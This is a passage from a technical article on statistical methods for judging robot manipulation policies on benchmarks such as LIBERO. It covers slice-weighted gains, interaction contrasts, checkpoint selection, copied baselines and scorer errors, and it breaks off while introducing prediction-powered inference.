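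On LIBERO, 19.8% of record claims were provably significant, compared with 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. Jiang and colleagues point out that RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 have fewer published results, so scores lie further apart and gains are easier to prove. The higher shares therefore don't show that these benchmarks are more precise.

If anything, the audit is lenient, because its test uses a normal approximation. Against a record of 97%, a result of 98.6% counts as certain to be significant, even when 15 discordant pairs favour the new policy and 7 favour the old one. The exact McNemar test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.067 for that split. Three additional successes count as potentially significant, but three discordant pairs that all favour the new policy have an exact p-value of 0.125.

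The four out of five LIBERO records that the averages can't prove may still be correct, and many would probably pass a paired test if the outcome of every rollout were available. Even a gain that fails such a test may be real but too small for 500 rollouts to detect. Jiang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks with fixed starts require these individual outcomes, and that each protocol state how large a gap counts as an improvement. On a suite with a record of 97%, a gain of one point falls between the bounds. If the old policy solved none of the starts that the new one failed, the five additional successes have an exact one-sided p-value of 0.03. A file with 500 ones and zeros for each policy would be enough to show this.

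## Detecting gains that exist only on easy slices

A new policy can raise a robot's overall success rate without performing any better under unfamiliar conditions. To detect this, the evaluator has to estimate the difference between the gains under familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Testing each slice separately isn't enough, because the gain can be statistically significant on one slice and not on another even when the true gains are equal.

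Suppose a lab retrains its policy for the cup task and runs the old and new versions from 100 matched starts in each slice. The numbers in the table are invented, but a real report should use the same format. All intervals are 95% intervals, with Wilson intervals for the rates and paired intervals for the gains. The p-values for the slices come from McNemar's exact test.

| Slice or summary | Old policy | New policy | Only new succeeds | Only old succeeds | Gain in points | p-value |
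|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% (71–87) | 92% (85–96) | 16 | 4 | 12 (3.6 to 20.4) | 0.012 |
| Interpolated | 70% (60–78) | 72% (63–80) | 11 | 9 | 2 (−6.8 to 10.8) | 0.82 |
| Shifted | 30% (22–40) | 30% (22–40) | 10 | 10 | 0 (−8.8 to 8.8) | 1 |
| All slices, equal weights | 60.0% | 64.7% | | | 4.7 (−0.3 to 9.7) | |
| All slices, weighted 80/10/10 | 74.0% | 83.8% | | | 9.8 (2.9 to 16.7) | |
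| Clean gain minus shifted gain | | | | | 12 (−0.2 to 24.2) | 0.05 |

### How the slice mix changes the headline

The two overall rows use the same 600 rollouts. With slice weights $w_k$ and slice gains $\hat{\Delta}_k$, the overall gain and its standard error are

$$\hat{\Delta}(w) = \sum_k w_k\,\hat{\Delta}_k, \qquad \text{SE}(w) = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,\text{SE}_k^2}.$$

Changing the weights from equal to 80% clean raises the gain from 4.7 to 9.8 points. The interval then lies entirely above zero, so a laboratory that chose the weights after seeing the results could turn an inconclusive test into a significant one. With 80% shifted conditions and 10% of each of the other two kinds, the gain would be only 1.4 points.

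Weights can also reverse a ranking if the new policy is better in one slice and worse in another. If it gains $g$ points on clean starts and loses $l$ points on shifted ones, it leads overall only when the clean share of the test exceeds

$$w^* = \frac{l}{g + l}.$$

If a policy gains 12 points on clean rollouts and loses 6 on shifted ones, its average change is zero when one third of rollouts are clean. Reporting this break-even share, $w^*$, lets readers compare it with the share of clean conditions they expect.

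As in the shirt-folding trials, the ranking can also reverse if the policies are tested on different mixes of slices, even when the new policy does no worse on any slice. The old policy would score 74.0% if 80% of its starts were clean, nine points more than the new policy with an equal mix of slices.

### The interaction contrast

The interaction contrast is the gain in one slice minus the gain in another:

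$$\hat{C} = \hat{\Delta}_{\text{clean}} - \hat{\Delta}_{\text{shifted}}.$$

If the two slices use different starts, their errors are independent and the variances add up. Each slice's standard error comes from the paired interval in the previous section, and the standard error of the contrast is

$$\text{SE}_C = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{clean}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{shifted}}^2}.$$

In the example, the standard errors are 4.31 points for the clean gain and 4.47 for the shifted gain, so the standard error of the contrast is 6.21 points. The 95% interval for the contrast is $12 \pm 12.2$ points, which just includes zero.

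A true gain of six points in both slices would fit the data fairly well, even though the measured clean gain is clearly significant and the measured shifted gain is exactly zero. The clean result would then be 1.4 standard errors too high and the shifted result 1.3 too low. A significant clean gain and a non-significant shifted one therefore don't show that the gains differ. The contrast is harder to measure than either gain. If both slices have the same size and similar scatter, estimating the contrast as precisely as a single gain takes twice as many starts per slice.

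Reusing the starts can help. The evaluator places the cup on a spot, runs both policies with the camera in its usual place, and runs both again from the same spot with the camera moved. For start $i$ of the $n$ starts, let $d_i$ be 1 if only the new policy succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The four rollouts give one double difference, $e_i = d_{i,\text{clean}} - d_{i,\text{shifted}}$, and the standard error becomes

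$$\text{SE}_C = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2 - \frac{\left(\sum_i e_i\right)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose the same policy wins alone under both conditions at seven of the 100 starts, and at one other start the lone winner changes between conditions. The sum of squares then falls from 40 to 28, the standard error falls from 6.21 to 5.15, and the interval for the contrast runs from 1.9 to 22.1 points. Because that interval excludes zero, this design would have detected a difference in gains with the same success rates. The design helps only if a start that favours one policy under clean conditions tends to favour it under the shift too. If the winners usually switched, the interval would get wider.

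### Ceilings and the choice of scale

If the baseline policy already succeeds in 97% of clean rollouts, a new policy can improve on it by at most three percentage points. With 100 matched starts, even a perfect new policy would win only three discordant pairs, for a p-value of 0.25. When the baseline is near 100%, failing to detect a gain on clean rollouts is therefore weak evidence that there is none. The same problem occurs in a shifted slice so hard that success rates are near 0%.

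Ceilings also make it hard to compare the sizes of gains. Suppose a new policy halves the failures everywhere, so that clean success rises from 97% to 98.5% and shifted success from 40% to 70%. The gains are 1.5 and 30 points, which looks like a large improvement in robustness, but they are equal as shares of failures removed. On a third scale, the odds $p/(1-p)$, or expected successes per failure, roughly double on clean starts and grow 3.5-fold on shifted ones. The same issue came up earlier with CALVIN, where the drops differed much more in completed instructions than in relative terms.

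Percentage points are the best default because they translate directly into additional completed tasks. The share of failures removed may matter more to a factory where every failure stops the line. The evaluator should choose the main measure before the test and also report the success rates, so that readers can calculate the other measures.

If the new policy is better in one slice and worse in the other, that holds whether the change is measured in percentage points, failures or odds. If it is better in both but by different amounts, the difference between the two gains may shrink, disappear or change sign on another scale.

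### A rule with three verdicts

To decide whether a gain carries over to shifted conditions, the evaluator also needs to fix the smallest gain that matters, $\delta$, before the test. A buyer might set $\delta$ at five points because a smaller gain wouldn't justify replacing the current policy.

| Verdict | Interval for the clean gain | Interval for the shifted gain |
|---|---|---|
| Broad gain | entirely above $\delta$ | entirely above $\delta$ |
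| Clean-only gain | entirely above $\delta$ | entirely below $\delta$ |
| Undecided | any other combination | any other combination |

"Clean-only" here means that the test has ruled out a shifted gain large enough to matter, though a small gain may remain. When both slices use the same $\delta$, the two separate intervals don't overlap, so the interval for the contrast excludes zero. If the clean baseline is near its ceiling, a five-point gain may be impossible, and the evaluator needs a smaller $\delta$ for the clean slice. The contrast interval may then include zero, so a clean-only verdict should also require that interval to be above zero.

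In the invented example, the verdict at $\delta = 5$ is "undecided" because the clean interval starts at 3.6 points, below $\delta$, and the shifted interval extends to 8.8, above it. With 1,000 starts per slice and the same rates, the clean interval would be 9.3 to 14.7 and the shifted interval −2.8 to 2.8, so the verdict would be a clean-only gain. With 1,000 starts per slice and a shifted gain of 8 points, the shifted interval would be about 5.3 to 10.7, and the gain would be broad.

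An evaluator who expects the rates in the example can use them to choose the number of starts. About 300 starts give an 80% chance that the interval for the clean gain lies above the five-point threshold, and about 630 give an 80% chance that the interval for the shifted gain lies below it. Ruling out a relevant gain takes more starts here because the true shifted gain of zero is five points from the threshold, while the clean gain is seven points from it.

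### Six policies within 1.58 points

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared six released policies on clean LIBERO, on the six LIBERO-Plus families that leave the instruction unchanged, and on LIBERO-Para, which rewords the instructions. The policies were not retrained for the shifted tests. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Clean LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus without language | LIBERO-Para |
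|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.10 | 73.91 | 75.73 |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.92 | 78.78 | 82.24 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.88 | 75.12 | 74.26 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.63 | 80.47 | 70.50 |
| FastWAM | 96.55 | 70.69 | 51.16 |
| π0.5 | 96.52 | 85.31 | 71.33 |

The policy with the lowest clean score has the highest LIBERO-Plus score. Across all six policies, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.37, though six is too few to establish a negative relationship. FastWAM and π0.5 are nearly tied on clean LIBERO but 20 points apart when the instructions are reworded.

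Clean scores span a narrower range than shifted scores partly because they are close to the 100% ceiling. The range is 1.58 points on clean LIBERO and 14.62 on LIBERO-Plus. The failure ratios are similar, since the weakest policy fails 1.8 times as often as the strongest on clean LIBERO and 2.0 times as often on LIBERO-Plus. However, the ratio on clean LIBERO is hard to measure because there are so few failures.

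The reversal between GR00T and π0.5 can't be explained this way. GR00T leads by 1.36 points under clean conditions and trails by 10.19 on LIBERO-Plus, so their order reverses on any scale. By the formula for $w^*$, GR00T would score higher overall only in a test with more than 88% clean rollouts. The runs for GR00T, π0.5 and FastWAM had passed the paper's checks for following the benchmark protocol. The other three policies had not passed them all, so their scores are provisional.

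The LIBERO-Plus average itself does not show where GR00T falls behind π0.5. About 60% of the overall deficit comes from altered starting poses of the robot, where GR00T succeeds in 38.4% of rollouts and π0.5 in 75.1%. In the other five families, GR00T trails by 4.9 points on average, mainly because of new object layouts and camera views. Its deficits with changed lighting, backgrounds and image noise are between two and three points. Someone whose robot always starts from the same pose would therefore have less reason to prefer π0.5, though still some.

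The ± value beside each score in the paper is the standard deviation over three runs of the same test conditions. Wang, Rao and colleagues warn against reading it as a confidence interval and do not claim paired significance. For example, π0.5 scored 97.93 ± 0.09 on LIBERO's Goal suite, but the standard error from testing 500 starts is about 0.6 points, seven times as large. GR00T's 1.36-point clean lead has a rough interval of 0.3 to 2.4 points if we count each of the 2,000 starts once and ignore the pairing. With $\delta = 1$ on the clean slice, GR00T's gain there would be undecided, but its shifted loss is far too large to be sampling error over thousands of test conditions.

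### A shifted gain concentrated in one suite

Gains can also be larger under shifted conditions. *PREM* (Huang, Zhang and Xie, 2026) adds a visual memory to π0.5. Each time the policy plans the robot's next movements, it predicts what the camera will see at the next planning step. It then updates its memory most strongly where the actual image differs from the prediction. Average success rose from 96.9% to 98.7% on clean LIBERO and from 25.7% to 43.1% on LIBERO-PRO with shifted object positions.

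Each setting had 2,000 rollouts per policy. If the rollouts are independent, the intervals for the gains are 0.9 to 2.8 points on clean LIBERO and 14.5 to 20.3 points under the shift. The gain is certainly not limited to clean LIBERO. Calling it broad would require thresholds set in advance, because the lower end of the clean interval is above half a point but just below one point.

The scale determines whether the memory helps more under shifted conditions. The table also includes DOMINO, a set of 35 tasks with moving objects, with training and testing both done under the benchmark's clean conditions.

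| Measure of the gain | Clean LIBERO | Shifted positions | DOMINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 96.9% to 98.7% | 25.7% to 43.1% | 9.6% to 20.7% |
| Gain in points | 1.8 | 17.4 | 11.1 |
| Relative increase in success | 2% | 68% | 115% |
| Share of failures removed | 59% | 23% | 12% |
| Factor by which the odds grew | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The gain on shifted LIBERO is almost ten times the gain on clean LIBERO in percentage points, but the policy removed a larger share of the failures on clean LIBERO, and the odds of success grew by similar factors on both. DOMINO's tasks are hard but not shifted, and it also shows a large percentage-point gain from a low baseline. Low baselines alone could therefore explain much of the difference between clean and shifted LIBERO.

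The averages don't show that most of the gain with shifted positions came from LIBERO's Object suite, where success rose 51.2 points, from 16.2% to 67.4%. That suite accounted for 256 of the 348 additional successes across the four suites. The other three gained about 6 points on average, from 29% to 35%. On clean LIBERO, 24 of the 37 additional successes came from the suite of long tasks and only 4 from the Object suite.

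Within the Object suite, the odds grew 1.8-fold on clean starts and nearly 11-fold with shifted positions, so the shifted gain is larger in both points and odds. "Robust to shifted positions" is therefore well supported for the Object tasks but less so in general. If the four suites were a random sample of kinds of task, the interval for the average gain on new kinds would run at least from −18 to 53 points. The suites aren't a random sample, but the calculation shows how much the average depends on one of them. A useful follow-up would be to identify what the Object tasks have in common and test the policy on new tasks that share it.

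### Counting significant tasks in the Toyota study

The Toyota study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, tested whether policies pretrained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on one were more robust than policies trained on that task alone. In simulation, the "nominal" starts were new draws from the training distribution, so they correspond to an interpolated slice. The simulated shifts mostly changed the scene's appearance, with new lighting, textures and camera settings. On the physical robots, the shifts were unfamiliar objects or a different robot station.

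The study supports its claim of greater robustness partly by counting the tasks on which the fine-tuned policy was significantly better.

| Tasks and measure | Nominal conditions | Shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, in the pretraining data, success | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Simulated, simple and new, success | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Simulated, complex and new, success | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
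| Simulated, complex and new, milestones reached | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Physical, in the pretraining data, success | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

The physical row counts combinations of task and shift because some tasks faced both kinds of shift. The rise from 3 to 10 is impressive, but the counts for complex simulated tasks and physical tasks fall. The policies succeed on few complex tasks under the shift, so their success rates can't differ much there, but milestones still separate the policies on four of the five.

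Even a clear rise in the number of significant results doesn't prove that the gains grew. With 200 rollouts per policy, an increase in success rate from 50% to 60% gives a p-value of about 0.04, while an increase from 10% to 20% gives about 0.005. The study compared three policies on each of the 16 tasks and corrected for three comparisons, so only the second increase would have been significant. A shift that lowers success rates can therefore increase the number of significant results even if the gains in percentage points stay the same.

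The average over the 16 tasks is better evidence. Barreiros and colleagues report that the gap between the two policies widened under the shift, but they don't give an interval for the widening. Their accompanying data set, *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* (2026), lists the outcome of each rollout by task, policy and condition, so readers can calculate one. With about 3,200 rollouts per policy and condition, an unpaired calculation, which needs only the totals, would give a half-width of at most 3.5 points for these 16 tasks. The data set has no column for the start, so a paired analysis would have to assume that the outcomes appear in the same order for every policy, and that order no longer lines up where rollouts are missing.

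On the physical robots, the contrast is much less precise. It combines four success rates from 50 rollouts each. If those rates are near 50% and the rollouts aren't paired, the 95% confidence interval for the contrast is about ±28 points.

The paper itself prints enough nominal success rates to recalculate the gain on a few tasks, here with unpaired Newcombe intervals.

| Task under nominal conditions | Single-task policy | Fine-tuned policy | Gain in points |
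|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a cup upside down, simulated | 137 of 200 | 67 of 200 | −35 (−44 to −25) |
| Turn a mug right side up, simulated | 75 of 200 | 93 of 200 | 9 (−1 to 18) |
| Put a kiwi in the centre, simulated | 27 of 200 | 18 of 200 | −4.5 (−11 to 2) |
| Turn a mug right side up, physical | 42 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 4 (−10 to 18) |
| Put a kiwi in the centre, physical | 22 of 50 | 41 of 50 | 38 (19 to 53) |

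The cup task has an unusual influence on the contrast. In 89 of its 200 nominal rollouts, the fine-tuned policy never left the starting pose before time ran out, but Barreiros and colleagues did not observe this behaviour under the shift. The policy's 35-point loss on this task lowers the average nominal gain over the 16 tasks by 2.2 points. If the two policies tied on this task under the shift, the average gap would widen by the same 2.2 points only because a failure under familiar conditions had disappeared. An analysis of the public data should therefore report the contrast both with and without the cup task.

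## Detecting gains produced by the evaluation itself

A success count can rise because of an evaluation artifact, a feature of the test procedure that changes the score without a matching change in the ability being measured. The verdicts in the previous section assume that this has not happened. Confidence intervals don't detect artifacts, and running more rollouts only measures the wrong quantity more precisely. But most artifacts affect some slices more than others, and this pattern helps to identify them.

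### Shortcuts around the tested ability

A shortcut is a way to score well on a benchmark without the ability it is meant to test. To look for one, Jiang and colleagues built a deliberately limited policy, a probe with 0.09 billion parameters. It has an image encoder and a small network that outputs actions, but no language encoder and no large-scale robot pretraining. Because each LIBERO task has a fixed instruction, the probe replaces the sentence with a learned vector looked up by task number. The table shows success rates in per cent.

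| LIBERO suite | Probe, best checkpoint | Probe, final checkpoint | OpenVLA | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0 | 98.2 | 84.7 | 99.8 |
| Object | 100.0 | 99.4 | 88.4 | 100.0 |
| Goal | 98.8 | 94.8 | 79.2 | 99.5 |
| Long | 92.4 | 88.0 | 53.7 | 98.8 |

A high LIBERO score therefore doesn't by itself show that a policy understands language or benefits from robot pretraining. A high-scoring policy may still do both, since a capable policy would score well too. The probe had to grasp and place objects using camera images, so the benchmark still tests some motor skill.

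The shortcut works less well on other benchmarks. The probe completed an average of 3.24 of five instructions in CALVIN's most common protocol, where the best published result is 4.78. It reached 60.4% on RoboTwin 2.0 under clean conditions, where the best policy reached 95.8%, and 18.8% on RoboCasa, where the best reached 79.2%. These low scores rule out only this shortcut, and policies could still exploit others on the same benchmarks.

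A policy that relies on a shortcut keeps its score under changes that let the familiar movement still work, such as rewording an instruction, and fails under changes that require a different movement, such as swapping the positions of two objects. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, call the first kind nuisance changes and the second counterfactual changes. Averaging scores across both kinds hides the shortcut. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, point out that OpenVLA scores 52% overall on LIBERO-PRO but solves none of the tests with shifted positions or changed tasks.

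### Altered instructions and replaced objects

To see what policies had memorised, Zhou and colleagues changed a LIBERO task in which the robot puts a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm grasped the can. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood. When they put the bottle back and replaced the instruction with a meaningless string such as "xxx", the arm still put the dressing into the basket. They conclude that the policies mostly replay memorised movements.

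These were qualitative examples without success counts, and they can be interpreted another way. A meaningless string has no correct response, and the training demonstrations never showed the robot declining to act. Changing the instruction to name a different object in the scene is more informative, because the policy then has a valid alternative. When Fei and colleagues ran this test on LIBERO's Object suite, the policies continued to carry out the original task.

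Chen and colleagues ran 381 rollouts of π0.5 under changes of this sort and labelled what the arm did. It repeated the original task in 52% of rollouts and carried out another task from the training data in 15%. A few more rollouts mixed familiar movements, bringing the total that followed familiar behaviour to 69%. Another 27% met the new requirement at least approximately, and 4% had no coherent movement. A second person labelled 117 of the rollouts, and agreement on which ones followed familiar behaviour was good (κ = 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The changes were chosen to expose such failures, so 69% doesn't estimate how often they occur in ordinary use.

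π0.5 switched to the wrong task when the words changed, which a policy that ignored language would not do. It also used visual input. It followed a target that had moved 10 cm, and in all nine rollouts in which the objects had been both swapped and displaced, it tracked the displaced object that now stood in the target's usual place. Memorisation therefore describes how the policy chose a movement better than how it carried the movement out.

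Removing or scrambling an input is a more general test for shortcuts. If a task can't be solved without reading the instruction, and success stays the same with a blank instruction, the policy must be getting the information from somewhere else. A drop is harder to interpret, since the blank input may simply be unfamiliar. Singh and Kanjilal reduced this problem in RageVLA, which receives a list of object positions along with the camera images, by randomly leaving out inputs during training. Shuffling the listed positions while leaving the images correct lowered success on LIBERO's Object suite from 96.5% to 21.5% (200 rollouts each), so the policy clearly depends on the list.

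### Choosing the best checkpoint on the test set

Developers save a policy at several points during training, and each saved version is a checkpoint. Testing several checkpoints and reporting only the best can raise the reported score. In the table above, the probe averages 97.6% over the four suites at its best checkpoints and 95.1% at its final ones. LIBERO has no separate validation set, so developers can choose checkpoints by test score, which Jiang and colleagues consider a weakness of the benchmark. The shortcut finding also holds at the final checkpoints, although the researchers tuned the training settings on the test suites.

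Part of such a gain can be pure chance. If $K$ checkpoints all have the true success rate $p$, and each is scored on $n$ independent rollouts, the expected best score is roughly

$$p + c_K \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $c_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal values. For ten checkpoints, $c_K = 1.54$. With a true rate of 90% and 500 rollouts each, the standard error is 1.34 points, so the best score is about 2.1 points too high. The effect is much larger in a small shifted slice.

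| Checkpoints compared | Inflation at 90%, 500 rollouts | Inflation at 50%, 50 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.6 points | 8 points |
| 10 | 2.1 points | 11 points |
| 20 | 2.5 points | 13 points |

Chance affects checkpoints tested from the same starts in somewhat similar ways, which reduces the inflation. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, ten checkpoints inflate the score on the larger test by about 1.5 points. The probe's differences of 4.0 points on the Goal suite and 4.4 on the Long suite are larger than chance alone would usually produce, so some of its checkpoints were probably better than others.

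Choosing a checkpoint by its score on one slice inflates the result on that slice. If a developer chooses by clean score and then runs the checkpoint once under shifted conditions, the false gain appears only on the clean slice, whereas choosing by shifted score creates a false gain in robustness. A developer who picks a different checkpoint for each slice can report a row of results that no single policy achieves.

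As with task screening, the remedy is to select the checkpoint on one set of starts and measure it on another. The score from the second set should replace the first even if the two don't differ significantly, because 500 rollouts are too few to detect an inflation of two points reliably. The baseline needs the same treatment, because a new method with ten checkpoints to choose from will tend to beat an equally good baseline with one.

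### Training data placed beside the test

SimplerEnv is meant for policies trained on real-world recordings, but its rules don't restrict the training data. Jiang and colleagues exploited this by writing a program that performs the four WidowX tasks in the simulator. For each task they recorded 120 demonstrations, five at each of the 24 official starts, with the objects moved by about 2.5 mm and turned by up to 15 degrees.

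They then trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy for each task. The four policies succeeded from 24, 23, 21 and 23 of the 24 starts, or 91 out of 96 in total. X-VLA, which has 0.9 billion parameters and broad pretraining, has a published score of 92 out of 96.

This result shows that a policy can score about 95% on this benchmark without transferring anything from real recordings to the simulator. It is not a fair comparison with X-VLA, and Jiang and colleagues don't present it as one. The policies had different training data, and the researchers tuned their demonstration program to score well on these starts. A fair comparison would train both designs on the same demonstrations and test them on starts that nobody had used for tuning.

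The example also shows why a low probe score doesn't prove that a benchmark is sound. A version of the probe that took text input and was trained on the usual real-robot recordings had scored 0% on the same four tasks.

Whether a start counts as clean or shifted depends on the policy's training data. The official starts are practically clean for the small policies but shifted for a policy trained only on real recordings. Moving the objects a few centimetres should therefore hurt a policy much more if it depends on demonstrations close to the test starts. X-VLA lost only four points when Jiang and colleagues drew new starts for the stacking task, which gives little reason to suspect that it depends on the official ones.

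Broader training data raises the same question in a less extreme form. RageVLA averages 55% on the LIBERO-PRO tests with shifted positions and changed tasks, compared with at most 11% for the earlier policies in its table. Its developers generated 132,610 training trajectories, most of them with objects and furniture placed at random across the workspace. They took no layouts from LIBERO-PRO but acknowledge that random placement can produce its swapped layouts. The position tests are therefore closer to an interpolated slice for RageVLA than for π0.5. A buyer still benefits from the wider coverage, but the score can't be used to determine how much of the gain comes from the policy's design.

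Separating the effect of new training data from that of a new training objective requires training with and without the new objective on the same data. Chen and colleagues did this for a method that adds rearranged demonstrations and also changes the objective. On tests with swapped objects, the full method raised the average success of π0.5 from 36% to 59%. Most of the gain came from the new demonstrations. With the same data, the new objective added 2 to 5 points on three of the four suites.

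### Different protocols and copied baselines

Many papers copy the baseline's score from an earlier paper or a leaderboard and run only their own policy. The reported gain then includes the effect of any difference between the two test procedures. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang et al.) lists the usual differences, including checkpoints, prompts, the software between policy and simulator, the number of trials and the rule for ending a rollout.

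On LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks, for example, the evaluation program has to give the policy the new instruction and check for the new goal. If it sent the old instruction but checked for the new goal, even a perfect policy would fail. Singh and Kanjilal found that the leaderboard results for these tasks depend on which instruction the policy received. π0.5 averages 1% on the leaderboard, but 26% in an independent rerun that takes the instruction from the new task's own file. RageVLA averages 52% with the instruction from the same file, so its lead over π0.5 is 26 points instead of 51.

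Other papers have reused the low figures. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) takes its baselines from another paper, where π0.5 scores 1% or 2% on changed tasks in every suite. Its own policy averages 47.75%. If that policy received the new instructions, replacing the copied baseline with the rerun would shrink its lead over π0.5 from 46.5 points to about 22.

An error of this kind tends to produce near-zero scores in one family of shifts, across suites and for unrelated policies. A real weakness can look the same, so telling them apart requires inspecting the instruction that reached the policy. Chen and colleagues corrected how instructions were delivered before running their own tests. Both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 still scored at least 42 points lower on swapped objects and changed tasks than on the original ones, so the correction changes the size of the problem but doesn't remove it.

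The number of rollouts per suite and shift also varies, from 500 in the original LIBERO-PRO tests to 200 in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* and 100 in *Video Prediction Policy 2*. Running fewer rollouts widens the intervals without favouring either policy, but a subset of the official starting states may be easier or harder than the full set.

Time limits can differ as well. Jiang and colleagues limited four SimplerEnv policies to the standard 60 steps on the stacking task and noted that several of the published scores came from longer limits. A distribution shift can slow a policy down, so giving only the new policy more time can make it look more robust. If the log contains the step at which each rollout succeeded, the evaluator can recalculate both policies' scores at any shorter limit.

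A paper creates a false gain if it leaves out impossible starts for its own policy but compares against a copied baseline result that includes them. Singh and Kanjilal kept starts with colliding objects in their main results. Removing such starts is also legitimate if the rule for dropping them applies to every policy and doesn't depend on any policy's outcome. Ma and colleagues recommend publishing time limits, retries and exclusion rules with each release so that readers can check the denominators.

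### False success labels

A rollout can also receive the wrong label. Let $\alpha$ be the share of true failures that the scorer labels as successes, and $\beta$ the share of true successes that it labels as failures. A policy with true success rate $p$ then has the expected recorded rate

$$q = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha = \alpha + p\,(1-\alpha-\beta).$$

With a false-positive rate $\alpha$ of 10% and no other errors, a true success rate of 30% under the shift is measured as $0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.10 = 37\%$. A true success rate of 95% on the clean slice rises by only half a point, because there are few failures to mislabel. The same false-positive rate in both slices therefore reduces the measured drop from 65 points to 58.5.

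If the scorer's error rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for both policies, the measured gain is the real gain multiplied by $1-\alpha-\beta$. If the error rates differ between policies, the scorer can show a gain where there is none or reverse a real one. The table assumes that the scorer recognises every true success.

| True rates of A and B | False-positive rates | Recorded rates | Recorded gain of B |
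|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 10% and 10% | 37% and 37% | 0 points |
| 30% and 30% | 10% and 20% | 37% and 44% | 7 points |
| 30% and 40% | 10% and 10% | 37% and 46% | 9 points |
| 40% and 30% | 10% and 30% | 46% and 51% | 5 points |

The second row could arise if B often leaves the cup at the edge of the shelf, where a camera can't show whether the gripper has let go. With 1,000 rollouts per policy, the 95% interval for the false gain would be 2.7 to 11.3 points, so the gain would look statistically significant.

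Automatic scorers make such errors often. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models that judge success from images or video, using 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model labels correctly. Guessing gives 50%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77%, with 90% on one set of real-robot tasks but only 60% on precise assembly, where success depends on small details of contact. If a scorer with 77% balanced accuracy mislabelled successes and failures at the same rate, a true gain of 20 points in success rate would appear as about 11.

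One source consists of 30 scripted kitchen attempts, all of which failed. Gemini 3 Flash labelled 18 of them as successes in the main test (a 60% false-positive rate) and 13 in another run (43%). Thirty staged failures can't establish its general error rate, but both rates are far above the 10% in our example.

A scorer's published accuracy may be a poor guide to these error rates. One specialised model, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored almost as well. On a balanced set, the model labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) therefore uses false-success recall, the share of true failures that a detector catches among rollouts already labelled as successes.

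Scorers adapted to a particular set-up can do better. *AutoEval* (2025), a system that tests policies on real robots without constant supervision, trains its scorers on about 1,000 labelled images per scene and uses only those with more than 95% accuracy. It checks them on roughly 100 other images and on images recorded while a person steers the robot. A score of 96 out of 100 has a Wilson interval of 90% to 98%, so a scorer that passes the threshold could still have a true accuracy below 95%. *RoboJev* (2026) reports 95.2% balanced accuracy on new recordings from SO-101, a low-cost arm, but weaker evidence for other settings.

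Distribution shift can change the scorer's errors as well as the policy's. Navasardyan and colleagues describe an attempt that a model scored as a success although two cameras showed the grapes still on the table. From a third camera, the grapes appeared to be between the gripper's jaws. If the evaluator moves the camera to test the policy and the scorer uses the same images, the scorer's error rate may change too. Scoring from a separate camera that stays fixed in every slice avoids this.

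When the two error rates are known, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

The error rates have to come from the same policy and slice, and the interval must account for the uncertainty in those rates. Average rates from another laboratory's videos would not correct an error that affects only one of the policies.

### An order of checks

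The checks can follow an order in which each one makes the next easier to interpret:

1. Rerun the baseline next to the new policy, with the same starts, instructions, time limit, exclusions and scorer. If the gain disappears, the remaining checks are unnecessary. If the baseline isn't available, the report should mark its score as copied.
2. Freeze one checkpoint per method before looking at any test result, and use it in every slice. Otherwise, developers can select again after each of the following checks.
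3. Redraw the starts from the same range and run both policies on them. If only the new policy's score falls, checkpoint selection or training data close to the old starts may explain its gain. If both fall by similar amounts, the new starts are probably harder.
4. Remove or scramble an input that the task requires, such as the instruction in a scene with several possible goals. A score that stays high points to a shortcut, and the claimed ability needs a different test.
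5. Have someone relabel a random sample of rollouts without knowing the policy, the slice or the original label. The sample should include recorded successes and recorded failures from every combination of policy and slice. If it contains 50 true failures from one combination and the scorer had called 5 of them successes, the interval for that false-positive rate is 4% to 21%, which is still too wide to support a claimed gain of a few points in a slice where most rollouts fail.

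## Narrowing the intervals with simulation and offline data

With 50 physical rollouts in a slice, the Wilson interval near a success rate of 50% is about 27 percentage points wide, and many laboratories can't afford more rollouts. Simulated rollouts are far cheaper, but on their own they only measure how well the policy does in the simulator. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines the two, using many simulated rollouts to narrow the interval and a few physical ones to correct the simulator's bias.

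### The prediction-powered estimate

Suppose an evaluator draws cup positions at random for the moved-camera slice. For $n$ of them, the policy runs both on the robot, with outcome $Y_i$, and in a simulated copy of the scene, with outcome $f_i$. For another $N$ positions, it runs only in simulation. The estimate of the real success rate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i).$$

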